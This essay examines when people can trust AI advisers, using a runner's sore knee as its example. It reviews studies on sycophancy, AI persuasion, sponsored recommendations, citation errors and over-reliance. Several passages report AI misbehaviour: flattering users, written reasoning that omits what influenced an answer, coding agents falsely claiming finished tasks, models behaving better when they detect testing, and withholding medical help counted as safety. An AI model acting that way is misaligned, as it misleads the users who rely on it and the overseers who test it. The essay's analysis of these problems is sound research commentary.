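People who ask for advice usually want to act on it soon. Suppose Martin, who is 58, has had a sore knee for a month and wants to know whether to keep training for a spring marathon. A research paper on knee injuries would describe what happened to several hundred other runners, and referees would have read it before publication. Advice has to fit his own knee, his medical history and how much the race means to him. He will probably get it in private and act on it that evening, and nobody will review it. If he gets bad advice to keep training, he may never know, because he can't see how his knee would have healed if he had rested.

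Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, mention medical, financial, legal and career advice among the common uses of chatbots. They note that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

### What makes an adviser trustworthy

An adviser needs to know the subject and the case, say how sure he is, and choose what to say for the sake of the person he is advising. This last requirement is close to the good will that Annette Baier put at the centre of trust. It matters more in advice than in a paper because an adviser picks a few points out of hundreds that are true, so a salesman, for example, can sell a customer the wrong shoes without saying anything false.

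Martin's doctor does well on all these counts. She has seen many knees and can examine this one, she can admit that she isn't sure without a scan, and her profession obliges her to put his health first. Money can still bias medical advice. If a surgeon earns more by operating, Martin should want a second opinion from someone who doesn't.

The assistant in a running shop may know more about shoes than the doctor does, and he may be honest enough to say that no shoe cures a bad knee. But he earns commission, so Martin shouldn't count on him to say that the old shoes are fine. Martin can still rely on him to measure his feet properly, since a customer with blisters won't come back.

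A chatbot can draw on more medical writing than either of them has read, but it can't press on the knee, and it may sound equally sure whether or not it has the facts it needs. Philosophers haven't settled whether it can care about Martin. It earns no commission, but the company behind it may gain if he pays for a subscription, clicks on an advert or enjoys the conversation, and he would enjoy hearing that he can run.

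### Two proposals for judging AI sources

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed three properties for a trustworthy AI source. First, it should be competent, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping its answers consistent as the world changes. A tester could tell a system that there is a new pope and check whether its answers about the Church's views change too. Second, its claims should be falsifiable, so that someone can find out if they are wrong. On request, it should explain its evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. Third, it should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions.

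Marchal and colleagues also want these systems to serve people's long-term goals as thinkers. One test is whether a system respectfully challenges a false assumption in the question. They admit this may annoy people. Martin might switch to a more agreeable chatbot, and a company that makes money by keeping users has a reason to offer him one. Explanations can backfire too, because people may ignore long ones or trust an answer more merely because it comes with an explanation. Any damage to people's thinking could take years to appear, and by then the developer would have replaced the system.

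The August 2026 framework by Karnatak and colleagues has three conditions for judging whether a particular person reading a particular answer has adequate grounds to rely on it.

The system must show humility by signalling the limits of its answers in a way the user can act on, and it must do so throughout the conversation. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. A test of first answers alone would miss this false confirmation. Users can also misread humility. A research assistant built on World Bank reports declined 40 to 70% of questions when it held about 50 reports, and users thought the system was weak. Once it held more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

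Users also need access to the grounds for an answer, which takes more than a list of citations. They must be able to check whether a source supports the claim, find out why the system chose that source, and get mistakes corrected. Researchers could measure this by giving professionals a realistic amount of time to do these things and counting how many succeed.

The last condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, which means not discounting people's knowledge or need for guidance because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues cite IatroBench, a set of medical test cases. Across five models, the same case got more complete guidance when it appeared to come from a doctor than from a patient. An automated judge rated as harmless 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful for withholding help, so a poorly designed test could count unhelpful caution as safety.

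A system has to do well enough on each condition, and a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. That seems right, but Karnatak and colleagues don't say how well a system has to do, and they consider the methods for testing the last condition the least developed.

Neither proposal fully covers the adviser's interests. A shoe company's chatbot could state its uncertainty, link every claim to a good source, treat all customers alike and still recommend only its own shoes. Access would help if it let Martin see that the chatbot had searched only one company's catalogue. Marchal and colleagues come closer by asking whose goals a system serves, but they focus mostly on what people come to know, and Martin also cares about what happens to his knee.

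### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is putting agreement with the user ahead of truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a simple way to test for it. Researchers take a multiple-choice question that a model answers correctly and add one sentence in favour of a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is B." In other versions, the sentence attributes the same opinion to a friend, an expert or a reference work. Switching to B may be reasonable, since a sensible person might also reconsider after hearing that an expert disagrees. It looks more like sycophancy if the model gives way to the user's opinion but not to the same opinion from a stranger.

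Personal advice can seldom be checked against a correct answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

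The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Half of them got a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards these people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have been equally justified on average. The chatbot's manner therefore explains the difference, even though some people may well have been in the right. People also trusted the sycophantic version more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on users' ratings, they will reward sycophancy.

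In a more encouraging study, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or went straight to the decision. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet its users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had talked to no chatbot. Their accuracy also improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

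This is likely because people already knew most of the arguments for their own side, so they learned more from the five opposing arguments than from the eight supporting ones. The more sycophantic chatbot didn't provide this benefit, though it didn't make people more extreme than having no chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. A chatbot can be better than no adviser and worse than a franker one. The studies also involved different decisions, and it is easier to change your mind about a portfolio than about whether you treated your sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found about people's preferences. But that chatbot flattered people much more than ordinary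 models do, so perhaps people like about as much flattery as they now get.

One-sided advice does the most harm when people see no evidence against their view. In a classic puzzle, a player is told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and must work out what it is. If she suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and sees only examples like 8, 10, 12, she will become more confident, although the rule may be just "numbers that increase". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a rule-discovery task in which an AI could select examples to suit the user's guess. Examples selected this way made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their guesses. Every example was true, so testing for factual accuracy would not have caught the problem.

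An adviser should sometimes leave a person less sure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's confidence in their opinion fell in only 13.9% of discussions with an AI set up to be objective, and in 3.6% of those with the baseline version. The true difference could be much smaller or larger, and average confidence rose by a similar amount whichever version people used.

### Persuasion and accuracy

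A persuasive adviser, unlike a sycophantic one, changes people's views, possibly to wrong ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 13.

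The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

The number of claims also mattered more than whether they were true. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Those two counts rise and fall together, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned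 a lot from false claims, as they did from true ones.

A year earlier, the same lead author tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

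The researchers had told these models to change people's minds, and an ordinary chatbot may not have such instructions. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later. The fading is less reassuring for advice than for politics, because Martin will have run the marathon by then. Instead of reading 37 claims, he could protect himself a little by asking for the two that matter most and checking those.

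### Who pays for the answer

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT at the start of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* reports that they appear in a labelled section beneath the answers, and that OpenAI says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes or appear next to sensitive subjects such as personal health. Martin should therefore see none when he asks about his knee, though he may see some when he asks about shoes. Financial Express' *Another David takes on the Goliaths* reports that the adverts can draw on the conversation or the user's chat history, and that they bring in about $1 billion a year. Cumhuriyet's *ChatGPT içindeki reklamlar Türkiye'deki kullanıcılara da açıldı* reports that a user who has seen an advert can also choose to start a labelled conversation with an agent that the business sponsors.

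A label helps if the reader notices it and the answer above it is independent. Newspapers have long separated advertising from reporting in much the same way. But a reader can compare a newspaper with its rivals, whereas nobody else sees the answer Martin got.

Experiments show what could happen if the separation failed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose one of five books. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one. Between 22.4% and 61.1% did, depending on the version of the experiment. The lowest figure could easily be due to chance, but the highest is about three times what random choice would produce.

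Users can resist some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a user request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in all of them. According to the paper, educating users probably won't be enough when the sponsored products are harmful. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and those who trust their adviser are the least likely to suspect one.

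### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If Martin asked the chatbot why it recommended a shoe, its explanation might not describe how it reached that recommendation. The same is true of the reasoning that many systems write out before they answer. A model produces this reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing forces the words to match the calculations that led to the answer. Training may reward a correct answer or an explanation that people like, and a model can earn either reward without accurately explaining how it reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues warn that written reasoning may be a plausible justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

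Researchers can test this with the same method that exposes sycophancy. They add a hint to a question, and if the model changes its answer to match, they know the hint made a difference and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study cited by Marchal and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

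Written reasoning of this kind is more useful for catching bad faith than for ruling it out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a sponsor influenced an answer, and that when a sponsor does influence an answer, the reasoning mentions it a quarter of the time. If Martin finds the sponsor's name in the reasoning, he knows it influenced the answer, but not finding it lowers the chance only to about 16%.

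He may not always need to know the chatbot's real reasons. If the chatbot writes that pain on the stairs is a reason to stop running, he can ask a physiotherapist whether that is true, however the chatbot arrived at it. The real reasons matter more when he can't check the stated ones, or when the chatbot has left out something that would have changed his mind.

Besides leaving things out, an AI system can say something false because doing so helps it reach a goal. Coding agents that claim to have finished impossible tasks may be doing this, though some of those claims could be ordinary errors. False claims that consistently favour the agent's goal suggest deception, because ordinary errors should fall in all directions. Marchal and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents work with other agents, because they might learn that withholding information helps them. They suggest penalising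 an agent in training if it succeeds by misleading someone. But trainers can penalise only what they notice, so the agent might learn to deceive more skilfully. OpenAI reportedly withheld a new model in September 2026 after tests showed more deception.

### Evidence of good faith

People judge one another's motives partly by whether they are honest when it is against their own interests. A shop assistant who advises Martin to keep his old shoes loses a commission, so Martin has good reason to believe him next time. A chatbot makes no such sacrifice when it writes that it has Martin's interests at heart, and training could make it write that regardless of how it otherwise behaves.

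Testers can check whose interests an AI system serves by changing only a detail that shouldn't affect its advice. For example, they can ask for the best shoe for a sore knee 200 times, then ask again with a different company as the sponsor. If the recommendation changes to favour the sponsor, the system isn't serving the user. If this never happens in 200 pairs, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. The same method works for the user's opinion, job or willingness to pay. Testers don't need to decide whether the system has motives, because they are comparing only its answers.

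A system may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it, so these tests should look like ordinary conversations. Outsiders should run them, since a company may not want to publish a bad result. Someone would also have to repeat them whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or its advertising. Researchers are trying to get more direct evidence by altering parts of a model's internal calculations to see which ones affect its answer. Marchal and colleagues think this could one day show whether a stated reason was the real one, but they aren't sure it will work on the largest models.

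A company's conduct is evidence too. If it holds back a profitable model because of its own test results, it has given something up for caution, as the shop assistant did for honesty. But the company's interests can change, and a user can't see what instructions it has given the model today.

Martin can test a chatbot himself. He can ask it whether he should keep training, and mention how much he is looking forward to the race. Then, in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, he can describe the same knee as his brother's and say he thinks his brother should rest. If the chatbot agrees with him both times, he should see the doctor.

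## Whether people and machines are held to the same standards

Defenders of AI complain that sceptics ask things of it that they never ask of people. A patient, for example, would probably never test his doctor by describing the same knee twice and hinting at a different answer each time. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) discusses a version of this complaint that Zerilli and colleagues made in 2019. A hiring committee may tell a candidate that she lacks the relevant experience, but nobody expects it to describe what went on in its members' brains. Demanding to see all the inner workings of an AI system is asking for more than any committee could provide.

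Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that machines are held to a lower standard than people. A historian who made up one footnote in ten would lose her job, even if she had made up one in five the year before. People also keep using coding models that falsely report finishing impossible tasks, though a human programmer who did this would soon be fired.

### A test of even treatment

Both complaints can be right, because they are about different standards. People apply a standard evenly if they apply it to every source that poses the risk it protects against. To check this, one has to identify the risk and then ask which sources pose it.

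It can be fair to ask more of a chatbot than of a single doctor, because the chatbot answers millions of people. A bus driver has to pass a stricter medical examination than someone who drives a car to work. This is fair because the bus driver has passengers, and the same rule would apply to anyone who carried 50 people. Similarly, a handbook of drug doses that 100,000 doctors use needs more proofreading than one doctor's letter. *Truthful AI* (2021) also suggests that users may want different standards for a system that gives legal information and one that recommends television shows.

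The historian's false footnotes show that she is dishonest, which is a reason to doubt everything else she wrote. A model that makes up a reference may have no dishonest intentions, so there may be nobody to blame. But it has still presented a nonexistent source as real, so readers need to check its other references just as they would check hers.

### Six standards and five sources

The table applies six standards to a single expert, a politician's ghostwritten memoir, a collaboration of 1,000 scientists, a thermometer and an AI system.

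| Standard | Single expert | Ghostwritten book | 1,000 authors | Measuring instrument | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Varies, and the record is often hard to get | Depends on who supplied the facts | Often high, if members check one another | High within its tested range | High on familiar questions, lower on obscure ones |
| Checkability | Usually only by another expert | Public facts yes, private memories no | Only by another large team | Yes, against a known sample | Almost complete for formal proofs, partial for most other work |
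| Responsibility | The expert answers for all of it | The named author answers for words she didn't write | Each member answers for a part | The maker and user answer for it | A user or company may answer for it |
| Credit | Clear | Misleading | A name says little about who did what | Nobody expects any | No agreed rule |
| Understanding | Usually | The named author may have it | Members each have a part | None | Disputed, and perhaps no person has it either |
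| Good faith | Possible, and so is betrayal | Depends mostly on the named author | Members can expose one another | Doesn't apply | Testers can see whom its answers favour |

A thermometer has no responsibility, credit, understanding or good faith of its own, yet people sensibly rely on it. So a source doesn't need any of these to be worth relying on. But a thermometer shows only one number, while a chatbot can favour someone by what it leaves out, whether or not it has motives. Good faith matters in an adviser because advisers can do the same.

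A rule that authors must write their own words would exclude a politician's ghostwritten memoir, along with most ministers' speeches. Readers mostly tolerate the misleading name on the memoir's cover because they want to know what happened to the politician. A university wouldn't tolerate a ghostwritten thesis, since it is supposed to show what the student can do. Holding people and AI to the same standard would mean treating an AI-written memoir or thesis like a ghostwritten one.

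Requiring one person to understand and answer for the whole of a work would also exclude too much. SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of social science, involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 articles, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Nobody could have checked all of that alone. A weaker rule would require only that somebody can answer for each part. A well-run collaboration can meet that rule, but an AI-written argument that nobody has understood does not. The rule would also exclude a human team whose only statistician had died and left no notes, so it isn't biased against AI.

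Individual human experts would also fail some of the standards that people propose for AI. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say which signs she noticed. Hospitals are right to take her seriously if her past judgments have usually been correct, so we can't disqualify a source merely because nobody can trace how it reached its answer.

### How good people are

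AI's defenders often point out that people make mistakes too. In one part of SCORE, researchers repeated the studies behind 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the individual claims replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

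This doesn't mean that half the papers were wrong, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in a way that matters. The researchers selected only positive results, and luck will have made some of those look stronger than they were. Their 13 ways of judging success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so people on either side of an argument about AI could choose a human baseline that suits them.

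Citation errors are easier to define. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people checked claims in medical papers against the cited sources. Of about 32,000 claims, 16.9% misrepresented the source, including 8.0% that did so seriously. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. The papers date from 1984 to 2022, so almost none of these errors can come from ChatGPT. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but this falls to 17.0% under the newer way of counting. Other fields may be no better. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020) reports that one in four of some 250 citations checked in five leading science journals did not properly support the claim.

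Invented references are much rarer in print than serious misrepresentations of real sources. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*, the *Lancet* audit covered 97.1 million references, so the invented ones it found amount to about one in 24,000. Even if the share of invented references were 0.27%, the highest estimate for the same collection, serious misrepresentation would be about 30 times as common. People who worry only about invented references overlook this larger problem, which humans created without AI.

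Reviewers don't agree with one another very well either. The two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. Those two rates give a kappa of about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who check whether a source supports a claim agree much more closely. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas collected reported kappa, and it averaged 0.73.

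### When the comparison is fair

The 16.9% can't fairly be compared with the best system's 30% error rate in the *HalluHard* test. The test's questions were deliberately obscure and nobody had reviewed the answers, whereas authors, referees and editors had gone over the medical papers. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, the same library and a realistic amount of time, and have judges mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

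Comparing AI with people also requires choosing which people. Courts ask what a reasonable person could have done in the circumstances, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person. Medical authors misrepresent about one source in six, but a careful author could have reread the source, so their record doesn't excuse an AI system that does the same. The average matters when someone has to choose between the sources available to her. If a patient can't see a doctor until Monday, a chatbot that is worse than the doctor may still give better advice than her neighbour.

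AI can do more harm than people even at the same error rate. Errors tend to be correlated across AI models, so a second opinion from another model removes fewer of them than a reader would expect. AI also makes it easy to produce more work, and therefore more errors. *More Versus Better* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal Organization Science have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, with AI-generated writing accounting for nearly all of the rise. Suppose a journal can check 500 papers thoroughly, and a fifth of all papers contain a serious fault. If it receives 1,000 papers, about 100 faulty ones go unchecked. If it receives 1,420 with the same fault rate, about 184 do.

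AI errors also look different from human ones. A person who half remembers a paper may get the year wrong or leave out a co-author, and a careful reader can notice such mistakes. The invented references in the *Lancet* audit had no such warning signs, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. People also expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage an easier one, but this is less safe to assume of a model.

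Some differences favour machines. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists several advantages of algorithms over judges. An algorithm scores two identical cases the same way, which the same judge may not do. It is also easier to test for bias and much easier to correct than a judge, whose rulings higher courts often defer to. These advantages belong mainly to simple, public scoring rules. Outsiders can't inspect most leading language models, and a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Still, a developer can fix a fault for every user at once, while a medical school has to teach each student separately.

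### Changing only the label

Researchers can look for a double standard by showing people the same text with different labels. MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts two older findings that seem to conflict. An influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's advice over people's. Researchers have since tried to explain the difference by asking whether people think the machine is more capable and whether the decision calls for personal treatment.

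On average, people are slightly averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and estimated the aversion at 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a human source would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI source about 56% of the time. The paper also attributes much of the reported resistance to how researchers study it.

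*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, and 556 people chose which version better matched each style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels therefore raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points. When 13 AI models did the same task, the difference was 34.3 points, so using AI judges doesn't remove the bias toward work labelled as human.

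In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. The label on a comment had little effect on ratings of the sound comments but a large effect on ratings of the fallacious ones.

| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
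|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The AI label did not push ratings well below those for unlabelled comments, so readers were not unfairly harsh towards AI. They judged it about as strictly as an unknown author, and were lenient towards people. They also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label credited a person, with or without AI help. The three AI models that rated the same comments were hardly affected by the labels, unlike the models that judged Queneau, so the bias of AI judges seems to depend on the task.

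The quality of a text can matter more than its label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice whose real source and stated source varied separately. LLM-written advice scored 4.05 for quality and human-written advice scored 3.46, whatever the label. Labelling advice as human instead of AI raised its score from 3.60 to 3.91, a difference about half as large.

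If readers aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote a text, they guess. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found that 69 readers with training in machine learning couldn't reliably tell human abstracts from those that a small LLM had written or edited. The readers were confident in their guesses anyway, and those guesses affected their ratings. Readers who mark down text because it sounds like AI will therefore often mark down work that a person wrote.

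People can still have good reason to care about the source. In a survey experiment, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the nurse's advice more credible, which can be reasonable because a licence is evidence about things a patient can't check, just as authorship is evidence about a paper one hasn't finished assessing. But the logic of a news comment is all on the page, so the leniency that Nahar and colleagues found is a mistake. Landrum and colleagues also found that people trusted accurate advice less when it went against common sense, and that this affected trust about as much as the source did.

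### Relying on AI too much

People may give AI lower ratings and still follow it when making a decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts it as over-reliance when people accept incorrect outputs or delegate decisions they shouldn't.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the LLM always argued against that answer.

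| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students did not see it | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

The difference in the second row could easily be chance. Students who never saw the correct answers couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one, even after talking to it four times. Students who saw the answers learned to distrust the bad assistant and trust the good one, which made the good one better at misleading them at the end. A good track record is a sensible reason to believe a source, but relying on it is most dangerous when the source changes.

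In a fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both were called "an advisor". After the advice, people agreed with the LLM 83% of the time and with the person 65%, a difference the label can't explain. Knowing that the adviser is an AI doesn't offer much protection, because the students in the earlier experiment knew. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to argue against their own answer, so an expert might have persuaded more people. Still, 65% is high for a stranger, which suggests that people rely too easily on confident advice in general.

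Access to an AI's answers can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an LLM that nearly always got them wrong. In their second study, people without access to the LLM declined to answer 17% of the questions and answered 28% correctly. People who could consult it declined 1% and answered 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without access. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the LLM a little less and raised the share of correct answers to 17%.

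The questions were chosen to make the model fail, so these results don't measure how often AI advice is wrong. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, found that participants often recognised inaccurate answers and that accuracy affected their trust more than a confident tone did. Disclaimers were not a reliable safeguard. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, finding out the right answer soon afterwards helped most, but people can seldom do that with medical or legal advice, whether it comes from a machine or a professional.

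### Objections that no performance could answer

One way to sort the objections to AI is to ask which would still apply to a system that was right more often than the best expert in every field, cited its sources properly, noticed what others had left out and never favoured its owner. Complaints about invented references, weak research judgement and flattery would no longer apply. Nor would some objections that sound deeper, such as Pritchard's argument that generative AI could easily be wrong and the charge that it is indifferent to the truth.

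The system still couldn't give its word or suffer for a mistake. That counts against its trustworthiness only in the sense in which trust can be betrayed, and doesn't affect the accuracy of its work. How much it matters depends on whether money can make up for the loss. Suppose a surveyor misses a £20,000 fault in one house out of 50 and his insurer always pays, while the system misses it in one out of 500 and nobody pays. The buyer's expected loss is nothing with the surveyor and £40 with the system, so on cost alone she should prefer the surveyor, although he makes ten times as many mistakes. If the fault could bring the roof down on her children, no payment would be enough, and she should choose the system. Somebody could also insure the system's reports, which would remove most of the surveyor's advantage without improving the system.

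People can also object that they are owed reasons. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque decisions threaten the autonomy of the people they affect. A candidate who learns only that a perfect system has rejected her can't tell whether to get more experience or look for a different career. But the same would be true if a committee rejected her without explanation, so this standard applies equally to people and machines.

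Other objections that remain are about value. If the perfect system proved a theorem, a mathematician might regret that nobody had struggled with it, that she had lost the chance to solve it herself, or that no person yet understood why it was true. Some of these losses would grow as systems improved, because they would solve more problems before people did. These are good reasons to keep some work for people, or to pay people to study what the machine has found, but they give her no reason to think the theorem is false.
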